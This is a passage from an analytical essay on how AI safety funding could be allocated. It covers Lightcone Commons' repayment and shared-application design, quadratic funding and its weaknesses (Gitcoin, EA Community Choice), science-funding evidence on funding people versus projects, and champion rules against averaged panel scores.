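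Automatic repayment strongly favours safe choices. A grantor who starts with $100,000 and gets back 80% of what they give each round can eventually give away $500,000, while one who backs more unusual projects and gets back 50% can give away only $200,000. Funders who want grantors to take risks will therefore need to use the optional adjustments generously.

Repayment also changes small donors' incentives. In the discussion of Manifund's post on the timing of donations, a commenter imagined a small funder giving a project $50,000 and getting it back when Coefficient Giving later gave $500,000. The small funder would then want to back projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to fund anyway, instead of avoiding them. The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders are faster and do more good per dollar. Applicants would get money months earlier, but repayment would not help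 projects that large funders will never want.

Lightcone Commons has also tried to reduce the need to apply to funds separately. It imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Other funds can bring in proposals they are considering and look for partners to share the cost. Applications to the Epistemics Fund, which Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round automatically, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied.

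Sharing applications should reduce adverse selection, because a funder can see what others have already learned about an applicant. But it can also spread a bad first impression to every funder, because evaluators on one platform read each other's comments. An applicant who approaches four funders separately gets four fairly independent assessments.

Applicants also give up some privacy. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see an application by default, and may show it to outsiders for advice. The results may stay private, because funders choose whether to publish their grants and evaluators choose whether to publish their funding orders. Outsiders may therefore be unable to compare the evaluators' choices, though they can compare those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks.

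### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November, the platform's expected total was about $45 million, according to Manifund. The platform had stopped listing how much most funders were giving, so outsiders couldn't tell who was responsible for the increase.

The number of evaluators also grew, from seven at launch to 15. They include Mowshowitz and Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yafah Edelman of the forecasting and research group Epoch AI, and Caleb Parikh, who headed the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka had published a list of ten other people he hoped to recruit, and two of them, the writer Scott Alexander and Richard Ngo, had joined by November. Evaluators must be brought in by a funder or personally invited by Habryka, so his taste influences which evaluators are available,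 although funders decide how much to rely on them.

Recommendations were due around 23 October. On 1 November Manifold Markets announced that funders on the platform had jointly decided to give it $275,000. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had declared the round's grants final and posted a report on them. A second round is due to close in mid-December.

### Objections at the launch

One commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision, longer than at other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round, and that direct grants would be much faster. He hoped to run monthly rounds from early 2027 and decide within two or three weeks, and said he would be surprised if the platform didn't become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin. The first round finished roughly on time, which is encouraging,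 but monthly rounds would require far more work from part-time evaluators.

Another commenter, who had received a matching pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked what would happen to such pledges. Lightcone Commons gives them no special credit and leaves evaluators to judge whether they would attract new money. The commenter liked this, but pointed out that Coefficient Giving's money might count as a match for money Moskovitz gave through the platform, even though both come from the same fortune. Habryka didn't expect many people to ask for matching grants, and said Lightcone could release the money only as matching donations arrived, which would enforce a pledge but wouldn't stop money from the same fortune counting as a match.

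A researcher in India objected to Lightcone's warning that it probably couldn't send grants there. Indian law restricts foreign donations, but the researcher argued that it exempts payments for services, so Lightcone's company could hire people under research contracts. Habryka thought this was a fair point and promised to look into it. In November Lightcone Commons still listed India as a country where a grant was unlikely.

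Lightcone's staff read every application first, rate it from one to five stars and add a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. A commenter asked whether staff would only check that applications were clear and complete, or would steer money towards projects they liked. The answer matters more here than it would at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where recommenders have to skim every application. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests, and Mowshowitz plans to do so after struggling to keep track of more than 200 applications in that fund's 2026 round. This will let evaluators spend more time on what they understand, but an application with two stars and an unfamiliar topic may never get a second reader. Lightcone could find out how often this happens by hiding the stars on a random sample of applications and checking whether evaluators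 fund more of the poorly rated ones than they do when the stars are visible.

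## Quadratic funding: letting many small donors steer a matching pool

Lightcone Commons and the programmes before it rely on a few people chosen by a funder or organiser. Quadratic funding lets anyone who gives a few dollars influence how a large donor's matching pool is divided, using a formula based on the small donors' gifts.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the formula for sponsors who want to support useful projects but don't know which ones to choose. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

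F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

F is the project's total funding, and c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. The pool pays the difference between F and the sum of those gifts. Each project in the table raised $100 from its donors.

| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total funding | Paid by the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ten gifts of $10 | 31.6 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 100 gifts of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

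With equal gifts, doubling the number of donors quadruples the funding. If two groups each have 50 one-dollar donors, each group gets $2,500, but if they merged they would get $10,000. Buterin and colleagues count this as an advantage because it discourages fragmentation. A sponsor who wants several groups to try different approaches might disagree.

### Why selfish donors would give the right amount

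The formula is meant to fix free riding. Suppose 100 people use a free software tool, and F dollars of funding makes the tool worth 2√F dollars to each of them. In ordinary fundraising, users give only while another dollar of funding is worth at least a dollar to them personally, so they stop when the tool has $1 in total. The best level is $10,000, where another dollar is worth one cent to each of the 100 users, or one dollar altogether.

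Quadratic funding gets selfish users to this level in three steps:

1. Call the sum of all the square roots S. If one donor has given c, each extra cent from that donor raises the project's funding by about S/√c cents.
2. A selfish donor keeps giving until the last cent buys exactly one cent of personal benefit. At that point, one more dollar of funding is worth √c/S dollars to that donor.
3. Adding this up over all the donors gives S/S, or 1. One more dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly one dollar to the group, which is the condition for the best level.

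In the example, each user gives $1. An extra cent from any of them would raise the tool's funding by about $1, which is worth one cent to that user, so nobody wants to give more or less.

The proof assumes that each person gives under one identity, that nobody coordinates, that donors know the projects and each other's preferences, and that the pool can pay the full match. It also assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, an assumption that fits charity poorly. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that if donors care about each other, the formula provides too much funding.

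The overshoot can be large. If each user of the software tool values a dollar of benefit to any other user at one cent, the tool would receive about $39,600, nearly four times the best level. Total net benefit would fall from $10,000 to about $200. Most people who give to AI safety hope to help others, so the theory fits them poorly.

Donors also rarely know what others will give. The essay *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* draws on a 2022 paper by Freitas and Maldonado, which found that this uncertainty generally makes the formula inefficient. In some of the paper's cases, the formula becomes nearly efficient as the number of donors grows, but even then a much simpler rule usually does better. The essay also gives an example of how hard it is to choose the right gift. If 1,000 people each give $1 and one of them then gives a second dollar, the project gets about $829 more, which few donors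 would work out before giving.

### When the pool is too small

Full matching is expensive, so organisers usually scale the matches down. Suppose the three projects in the first table are the only ones in a round, and the pool has $1,080. The full matches would total $10,800, so the pool pays a tenth of each: $990 to the project with 100 donors, $90 to the one with ten and nothing to the one with a single donor.

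Donors then have less reason to give. Buterin and colleagues show that, when the pool pays a tenth of the match, donors stop at a level where another dollar of funding would be worth about $10 to the group. They argue that this is tolerable because the shortfall is about the same for every project with many donors, so the pool still goes to roughly the right projects. But *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* notes that their proof treats the scaling factor as fixed in advance. In practice it depends on what everyone gives, and nobody has proved the same result for that case.

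A limited pool also makes projects compete directly. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one. If enough bystanders sympathise with that one person and donate on their behalf, nearly the whole pool goes to the less valuable project.

### False accounts and friends

Someone who splits a $100 gift among ten false accounts raises the project's funding from $100 to $1,000. If the project is their own, this is theft. Buterin and colleagues say that quadratic funding can't work without reliable identity checks.

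They also calculate that if the pool pays a tenth of the match, fraud is profitable only with more than ten accounts. This is too optimistic, because the calculation leaves out most of the fraudster's own money, which the project also receives under their formula. A fraudster who gives $50 from each of two accounts would get back $110.

Quadratic voting, which applies square roots to votes instead of gifts, is also vulnerable to false accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes at several cryptocurrency organisations where people with more tokens have more votes. At one of them, the exchange Uniswap, an attacker with enough false accounts could match the honest voters for about $75,000. Without the square roots, this would cost about 4,000 times as much.

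Real people can also gain by trading favours. Suppose two donors have $100 each and different favourite projects. If each gives only to their own favourite, each project gets $100. If each gives $50 to both, and the pool pays in full, each project gets $200. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a similar trade under quadratic voting that increases each person's voting power by about 41%, even if false accounts are impossible.

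Cartels that want to pocket the money are less stable than groups of friends who sincerely want the same project to succeed. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project, the pool pays a tenth of the match the formula calls for, and they share the proceeds equally. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets a share and ends up about $800 better off than by contributing, so the cartel will probably fall apart. The friends have no such reason to cheat each other. Buterin and colleagues admit to "a bit of a paradox", since the formula is supposed to build communities but works properly only if their members have no strong ties outside the funding system.

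### Discounts for people who give together

Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* suggests a fix. The full match for a project is the sum of 2√(a × b) over every pair of its donors, where a and b are their two gifts. He multiplies each pair's term by M/(M + T). The organiser chooses M, and T is the sum of √(a × b) over all the projects that both donors support, so T measures how much they give together.

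With M set at $10, two people who each give $1 to one shared project keep 91% of their part of the match. If they each give $10, they keep half. No pair can get more than $20 out of the pool, however much they give.

This limits fraud very well, but it can also sharply reduce the match for donors who agree with each other. Suppose 100 people each give $10 to each of the same ten AI safety projects. Every pair of donors has a T of $100 and keeps only 9% of its match, so each project's match falls from $99,000 to $9,000. A project that received the same gifts from 100 donors who had no other projects in common would get a match of $49,500.

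A commenter raised this problem with the example of people who support every climate project. Buterin agreed that his rule discriminates against genuinely strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups already have ways to coordinate, such as social pressure, and need the subsidy less than people who wouldn't normally cooperate. That seems right for a family or a village, but it is less convincing for strangers who support the same projects because they have read the same evidence, since the formula treats them the same way as a cartel.

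Miller and colleagues designed a second repair, which compares groups of donors instead of pairs of donors. A project's match grows only if people in different groups support it. They tested it on the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, which had little information about its donors, so they treated the donors to each project as a group. Someone who gives to three projects belongs partly to each of three groups.

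Applied without changes, this formula gives no match to a project whose donors support nothing else, or whose donors all support exactly the same list of projects. A like-minded community therefore does worst when its donors agree completely. Organisers can reduce this effect by blending the results with those of the ordinary formula, as some Gitcoin organisers have done.

### Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin mostly supports open-source software and has distributed more than $50 million through quadratic funding, according to *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*. In 2024, using several methods, it gave $10.4 million to 1,743 grantees, or about $6,000 each, with the help of 141,500 donors, as Gitcoin's *Reflecting on 2024* (2024) reports. A typical round has a matching pool of $50,000 to $200,000 and a list of projects that staff or volunteers have vetted. Most rounds cap any one project's share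 of the pool.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six said the ordinary formula favoured the most popular projects too much. Donors didn't have time to read every description, so they gave to names they knew. One manager thought some teams were better at marketing than at building things. Another thought the problem partly corrected itself, because a heavily promoted project that delivers nothing loses its supporters after a round or two.

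All eight managers thought the group-based formula divided the money better. After Gitcoin introduced it in late 2023, 32 of the next 38 rounds used it, alone or combined with another formula, to distribute about $4 million of the $4.5 million available. But half of them worried that fewer people would take part, since a gift no longer guaranteed a larger match. One also complained that the formula penalised donors who had independently judged the same projects to be good.

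The new formula can change which projects get the most money. *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) reports on a round that used it. Its figures imply that a project with 22 donors got $2,596 from the pool, while one with 32 donors got $1,944. The organisers say a higher match per donor reflects a broader donor base, though the size of the gifts also matters.

The managers' choices are good evidence that they preferred the repair, but weaker evidence that it funded better projects, because nobody checked what the projects achieved and the researchers were evaluating their own design. In the researchers' simulations, the repair also did at least as well as the ordinary formula, but these simulations had 25 donors, one project and an unlimited pool, which is quite unlike a Gitcoin round.

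### EA Community Choice

Manifund tried quadratic funding among effective altruists in August and September 2024. An anonymous donor supplied $200,000. Half went to community members, who each got $100 to $800 to give away, depending on their roles in effective altruism, and the other half was the matching pool. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants.

Manifund suspected that local knowledge gets lost when a few grantmakers make most of the decisions. It suggested that people reward projects that had already helped them, and it let them give to projects they worked on if they disclosed their involvement. It was inclined not to allow negative votes, partly because of "bad vibes". The square roots reduced the advantage of a larger allowance, so a person with $800 had only about 2.8 times as much weight as someone with $100 if both gave everything to one project.

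A commenter on *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* noticed that the round differed from the theory in an important way, because people couldn't keep the money. In the theory, a gift shows how much someone values a project because they could have spent the money on themselves. In this round, someone who thought every project was mediocre had no reason to give less.

Manifund's account lists matches worth $99,230 to 54 projects.

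| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 |
| Act I, which studies how groups of AI systems and people interact | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals, a platform for ending factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute, which prepares young people to end factory farming | $10,071 |
| The other 50 projects | $35,485 |

Four of the 54 projects received 64% of the match, and half got less than $500 each. The formula tends to concentrate matching funds like this. If everyone gives $50, a project with 40 donors gets 130 times the match of a project with four.

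More than a third of the match went to animal welfare. Apart from Lightcone and Act I, the ten projects that were clearly about AI safety received about $4,100 between them. MATS, which won $289,000 in the S-process the next year, got $1,501. This is weak evidence that the participants thought little of MATS, because few of them had taken part in it and some may have assumed that larger funders would support it.

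In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a participant with $600 to give away wrote that they thought the round had revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community. Their partner had hoped to take part too, but others had already claimed all the money. The couple chose together and published notes on most of the projects. Those notes may help later grantmakers more than the match figures do.

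Manifund invited donors to sponsor similar rounds with a different focus, and suggested technical AI safety as an example. Its list of rounds doesn't include one on technical AI safety, and nobody else appears to have held one.

### The same three projects under different rules

Suppose a sponsor has $100,000 to divide among three projects. Sixty people mildly like a podcast about AI risk. Ten people who work in the field think highly of a small research lab. One expert thinks an idea is brilliant, but nobody else has heard of it.

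For quadratic funding, suppose the podcast's fans give $50 each, the lab's supporters give $800 each and the expert gives $5,000. In a vote, each of the 71 people votes for their favourite. For the S-process, suppose one recommender from each camp has an equal budget and sees value only in their own favourite. The table shows how each method divides the sponsor's money.

| Rule | Podcast | Lab | Obscure idea |
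|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, winner takes all | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Vote, money in proportion to votes | $84,500 | $14,100 | $1,400 |
| Quadratic funding | $71,100 | $28,900 | $0 |
| S-process | $33,300 | $33,300 | $33,300 |

Both kinds of vote count only how many people support a project. Ranked ballots do little to change this. In the 2024 *Donation Election* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, users paid into a shared fund and ranked the charities they wanted it to support. According to *2024 Donation Election results*, the organisers eliminated the least popular charity and transferred its votes, then repeated this until three were left. This keeps votes for unpopular charities from being wasted, but a first choice counts the same whether the voter is passionate or almost indifferent.

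Quadratic funding gives some weight to how strongly donors support a project. A gift 16 times as large counts four times as much in the sum of square roots, so the lab does better here than in either vote. But the number of donors still matters more, and the expert's $5,000 gets no match. Buterin and colleagues criticise majority voting for neglecting new kinds of projects whose value few people understand yet, but their own formula helps such a project only after it has several supporters.

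The S-process gives the most weight to intensity, but the result depends on who the recommenders are. If the sponsor had replaced the expert with a second fan of the podcast, the obscure idea would have received nothing.

The S-process needs a few people who can judge a wide range of applications, while quadratic funding needs many people who each know something about a few projects. If each participant in EA Community Choice spent an hour choosing, they spent 340 hours in total allocating $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its recommenders to spend 360 hours on a 2026 round that gave away more than $60 million.

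The sponsor did not pay for those 340 hours, and they were probably well spent where donors had used the projects they were funding. People know whether a forum, a course or a shared office has helped them, while a grantmaker would have to ask. Far fewer people can tell whether a new line of alignment research is promising, so a sponsor who wants to fund that research would do better to find those people and give them a budget.

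## Funding people instead of projects: the evidence from science

Manifund tells its regrantors to back people over projects. Science funders have argued about the same advice for decades, and thousands of their grants are old enough to judge by their results.

Few real schemes fund purely people or purely projects. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, describes the two extremes. A funder of projects pays for a well-defined piece of work and stops paying if it misses its goals. A funder of people gives a scientist whatever they need, requires no further reviews and never takes the money away. The best-known evidence comes from a scheme much closer to funding people. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, a recent paper on science philanthropy, still relies on that evidence when recommending long, flexible awards.

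### Hughes investigators and ordinary grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a large US charity that supports biomedical scientists at universities. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The schemes differed in several ways at the time:

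| | Hughes investigator | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers choose | A scientist | A project |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| If early work fails | A lenient first review, and two years of reduced funding for anyone not renewed | Renewal is unlikely |
| Changing direction | Encouraged | Harder, because the proposal sets out the work in advance |
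| Feedback | Detailed, from eminent scientists | More limited |

Hughes investigators are exceptional before they are appointed, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would show very little. Azoulay and his co-authors instead compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes for young biologists but had no Hughes appointment. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Hughes group, then measured how much each group's output changed over time.

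Judging by the comparison, Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and about 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Their research topics changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

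Hughes investigators had more flops, but they also wrote more papers, so the rise in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than people often suggest. Suppose a scientist would otherwise have published 100 papers, including five top papers and 20 flops. With the Hughes effects, the same scientist would publish 139 papers, including about ten top papers and 27 flops. The share of top papers would rise from 5% to 7%, while the share of flops would stay at about 20%. This calculation is rough because it combines three separate estimates, but it suggests that the appointment raised the hit rate without raising the share of papers that failed. The change in topics is stronger evidence that the investigators were exploring.

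### What else could explain the result

Hughes may have been good at spotting people who were about to do great work. The researchers couldn't adjust for exciting results that a scientist had discussed with colleagues but not yet published, because these don't appear in publication records. They argued that a group of rising stars shouldn't produce more flops, but that argument is weaker if flops rose only in proportion to the number of papers.

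Hughes investigators also had more money, and could hold NIH grants too. A bigger laboratory will publish more, but it's less obvious why a larger share of its papers would be among the most cited. Prestige could explain some of that, since a Hughes appointment attracts good students and readers may give more attention to papers from a famous laboratory.

Even if the scheme caused the whole improvement, a donor wouldn't know which part of it to copy. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, note that it is difficult to attribute the difference to any one feature of the grants, or to know how far the result generalises. The result is still decent evidence that the whole package helps excellent, established scientists.

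Later evidence supports one part of the explanation, that ordinary NIH funding discourages risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined whether grants were renewed after 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a grant's papers disrupted earlier work and how far the scientist had moved from their previous topics. Depending on the measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth, and the penalty was larger for novice investigators. This is what one would expect if Hughes investigators did better because they were free of the ordinary scheme. However, the data can't show that risk itself caused the refusals, and some of the refusals may have been right.

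### Other long grants have done less

The European Research Council (ERC) gives researchers generous five-year grants to pursue ambitious ideas. Its reviewers judge the person and the project together, so the program is more a test of long grants than of funding people.

*The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) compares applicants who narrowly won a European Research Council grant with those who narrowly missed one. The council ranks applicants and funds them in order until the money runs out, so people just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally good. Up to nine years later, the winners' publication records were not significantly better than the losers'. The winners had received more grants from other EU schemes, but not more grants in total, so the losers had apparently found money elsewhere.

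When Ghirelli and colleagues included applicants further from the funding cutoff, they found gains in five fields, including chemistry and medicine, which seem to come from the top-ranked winners. The best scientists may benefit most from a long grant, or the reviewers may have recognised people who were already improving. The Hughes comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

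The evidence on risk and novelty is also mixed. In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that ERC applicants with a history of risky research (judged by the novelty of their papers) were less likely to win, particularly early in their careers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) found that early-career winners then did more risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but senior winners did not. In *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz found no increase in the novelty of winners' research compared with that of equally excellent unsuccessful applicants.

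Myers and Tham tried to separate the effect of a grant's design from the effect of who wins it. They asked professors at about 150 US institutions to imagine receiving a grant of randomly chosen size and length, and to say how it would change their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A realistic change in a grant's size or length, of 15% to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it last another year.

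These are answers to a hypothetical question, and a slightly longer grant is a much smaller change than a Hughes appointment. In another survey, which Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists funded by Fast Grants, an emergency programme, said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Both surveys could be right, because removing nearly all the constraints might change a lot even if loosening one changes very little.

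NIH has also moved some of its money towards people. Its institute for general medical sciences runs a programme called MIRA, which gives scientists five years of support for a whole line of research instead of specific aims. In 2025 more than 70% of the scientists the institute funded through MIRA or its standard grants had a MIRA award, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of US biology societies. FASEB also reports that, in an early comparison, established scientists in the programme published more per year than matched scientists on standard grants and applied for fewer grants elsewhere.

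In the programme's first renewals, in 2021, 86% of awards were continued, compared with 45.3% of standard grants, according to FASEB. The institute decides which awards to renew, so the renewal rate mostly measures how secure the scientists' funding is. That security is part of what the programme offers, but it isn't evidence of better science.

A different measure of success can also reverse the result. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* found that NIH's outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar than its funding for its own scientists, who don't have to win a grant for each project. But the in-house funding produced more research that influenced later clinical work. Citation counts could also mislead AI safety donors, because a heavily cited paper may do little to make AI systems safer.

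### When small grants work

All of these awards are far larger than a typical regrant. The closest parallel in science comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, when public funding for research nearly disappeared. George Soros funded grants, typically of $500, to over 28,000 Soviet scientists. An eligibility formula largely decided who could get one, and *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compared scientists just above and below the cutoff. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

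This is encouraging for people who make small grants, but Ganguli attributes the large effect to the lack of other funding. The unsuccessful ERC applicants, by contrast, could usually get funding elsewhere. AI safety as a whole has a lot of money in 2026, but a student who wants to spend the summer on a research question may have none, and a few thousand dollars could decide whether they do it. Ganguli's result applies much less to an experienced engineer with savings and several job offers.

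The Soros programme funded people without asking for a project, but it didn't need anyone to recognise talent either, because it used a formula to choose them. Its success is therefore not evidence for a regrantor's judgement.

Other evidence suggests that early grants do more to keep people in a field than to improve their work. Ghirelli and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Wang and others that compared junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Those who missed were more likely to leave, but the ones who stayed went on to write papers that were cited more than the winners' papers. Keeping someone in AI safety could be very valuable if they turn out to be exceptional, but it could also delay a sensible decision to do something else.

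People with short records might still benefit from flexibility. *The geography of novel and atypical research* describes a comparison in Japan between competitive project grants and block funding, which institutions distribute internally. High-status scientists produced more novel work with project grants, while low-status researchers produced more with block funding. One explanation is that junior researchers have to write cautious proposals to win a competition, while famous scientists can propose something strange. A regrant that needs only a short conversation could spare junior researchers that caution. However, the comparison used existing funding and was not an experiment.

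A small grant can still produce useful results if the original idea fails. Austria's 1000 Ideas programme gives researchers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years to try risky projects. *Funding high-risk research*, by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), discusses an evaluation in which grantees described publishing new methods and unexpected findings from projects that hadn't gone to plan. It is unclear from the evaluation whether they could do so because the projects weren't very risky to begin with. Even these grants are many times larger than most regrants.

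### How much of the Hughes scheme a regrant contains

The table compares a Hughes appointment with a regrant of about $6,500, the median in Manifund's 2025 cycle.

| Ingredient | Does a small regrant have it? |
|---|---|
| Freedom to change direction | Usually, though there is little time to use it |
| Little paperwork | Yes, for each grant |
| Years of guaranteed support | No |
| Tolerance of early failure | Only partly: grantees keep the money but soon have to find more |
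| A strong record before selection | Sometimes |
| Selection by an expert panel | No, one regrantor is enough |
| Regular expert feedback | Sometimes, if the regrantor is also a mentor |
| Enough money to build a team | No |

Regranting mostly shares the features of person-based funding that are easy to provide. The features it lacks matter more, because scientists take risks when they expect to have time to recover from a failure. Someone with three months of funding has to show a promising result almost immediately, often to a funder who has never met them. They are in a worse position than an NIH grantee facing renewal, even if their first regrantor is very tolerant of failure.

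Short grants can also bring back the paperwork. Suppose a three-month regrant takes four hours to arrange and a five-year award takes 60. Someone living on regrants for five years would need 20 of them and spend 80 hours on the arrangements, not counting the time spent finding regrantors or the weeks without funding.

So the Hughes result gives little reason to expect a much higher hit rate from small grants to people than from small grants for projects. A modest improvement is plausible, since grantees can drop a bad idea without asking permission. This prediction deserves moderate confidence at most because, although the gap between the two schemes is very large, none of these studies randomly assigned small sums to people or projects. The question is still open even for ordinary science. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) includes a new study by Ohid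 Yaqub of the University of Sussex on funding people and projects.

A small improvement would also be hard to detect. Suppose 5% of project-based grants of this size become large successes. Among 146 grants, the number in Manifund's 2025 cycle, that would be about seven successes. If regrants got the full Hughes effect on top papers, their hit rate might be nearly 10%, or about 14 successes. With a fifth of that effect, it would be about 6%, or about nine. Luck alone would often move the total by two or three, so one cycle could reveal the full effect but not the smaller one.

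The case that small grants will help people enter the field or stay in it is stronger. The Soviet evidence supports it, as do some of Manifund's success stories, such as Rob Long's. How many of those people do something important depends mostly on whom the regrantors find.

A donor who wants more of the Hughes effect could use small grants as trials and then offer the most promising people two or three years of support, with a good chance of renewal. This would mean funding fewer people. A regrantor with $100,000 can make about 15 grants of $6,500, or pay one researcher for roughly a year. But the regrantor would have seen some of the researcher's work before making the larger grant, and the researcher could try something that takes longer than a summer.

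### Judging someone with almost no record

Hughes reviewers could read a decade of papers, while a regrantor considering a 22-year-old may have only the name of a university, a reference and an impression from a conversation. The regrantor could easily end up judging the applicant's credentials and connections. For an applicant without either, a written project proposal may be the best chance to show how they think.

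FEBS Network's *Fund the Research-er?*, a list of pros and cons by an early-career scientist, warns that funding people favours slick salespeople, and that one impressive quality can distort a reviewer's view of everything else. These biases are probably the strongest objection to funding people instead of projects when grants are small. Judging the person also gives regrantors more opportunity to favour people they already know, though how far they do so is a separate question.

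Funding projects instead of people isn't a complete protection. According to the same list, reviewers usually know who wrote a proposal, and projects almost never go as written. Neuronpedia, for example, began as a game. A polished proposal can also reflect good coaching or help from an AI model more than good ideas.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers rely less on past success than one might fear. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports on more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. People who won an early grant were more likely to win later ones, but mainly because they applied more often, not because reviewers favoured them. These were formal competitions, so regrantors may behave differently. The finding also makes a grantee's later fundraising a poorer measure of the regrantor's judgement, since an early grant may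 encourage the grantee to keep applying for money.

The best evidence about a person with a short record is a piece of their work. Hubinger knew Hoogland's work from mentoring him when he considered funding Timaeus, but most applicants have never been mentored by a regrantor. Regrantors could ask applicants they don't know for a few pages on a specific research question, or pay them for two weeks of work before deciding on a larger grant. Ten of these paid trials at $1,500 each would use 15% of a $100,000 budget, which seems reasonable if it lets a regrantor compare unknown applicants with people they already know.

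## One person's judgement against a panel's vote

A regrantor can fund an applicant whom everyone else would turn down. Most science funders instead send each proposal to several reviewers, average the scores and fund from the top of the list. But two US government agencies, a Danish foundation and many venture capital firms have let one person fund a proposal that others would have rejected. Their experience gives some idea of how regrantors will use the same power.

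### What an average leaves out

Suppose three reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5. One proposal gets 3, 3 and 3, and another gets 5, 3 and 1. Both average 3, though one reviewer gave the second the highest possible score. If the funder requires an average of 4, a single score of 1 rules a proposal out, because even 5, 5 and 1 average only 3.7. Averaging therefore gives anyone who strongly dislikes a proposal something close to a veto.

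Disagreements like this are common. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that in one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. Reviewers also seem to focus on risks. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock review comments, found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

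A champion rule would fund many of these proposals, which is useful only if the best projects tend to divide judges. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason why they might. In its model, a start-up's value is the sum of many traits, such as its technology, market and team, and each partner in a venture capital firm can judge only one of them.

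The result depends on how extreme the traits can be. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of $1 billion, one is probably very rich and the other isn't. If start-ups' traits vary like fortunes, an outstanding company will usually have one exceptional strength and be ordinary in other ways, so only one partner will be impressed. If the traits vary like heights, the best companies will impress nearly everyone, and a majority vote works better.

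Nobody knows which of these describes AI safety projects. Reviewers can also disagree because some are careless or don't know the subject well enough. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed roughly as much over conventional papers as over novel ones.

A champion rule also lets through more mistakes. Suppose 12 delegates consider an excellent but unusual project, and each has a 20% chance of seeing its merits. They also consider a bad project, which each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving. If they judge independently, the chance that each project gets money depends on how many supporters it needs:

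| Supporters needed | Excellent but unusual project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 46% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 44% | 2% |
| 7 (a majority) | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

The 46% is 1 − 0.95¹². Both columns assume that delegates judge independently, but real delegates share some opinions. If all 12 always agreed, the excellent project would get money 20% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, whatever the rule.

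### Energy projects that reviewers would have rejected

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds ambitious energy research for the US government, asks outside experts to score every full proposal. A programme director, a specialist hired for three years, then recommends which ones to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. They found that if the agency had funded the same number of proposals in order of average score, 55% of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015 would not have been funded.

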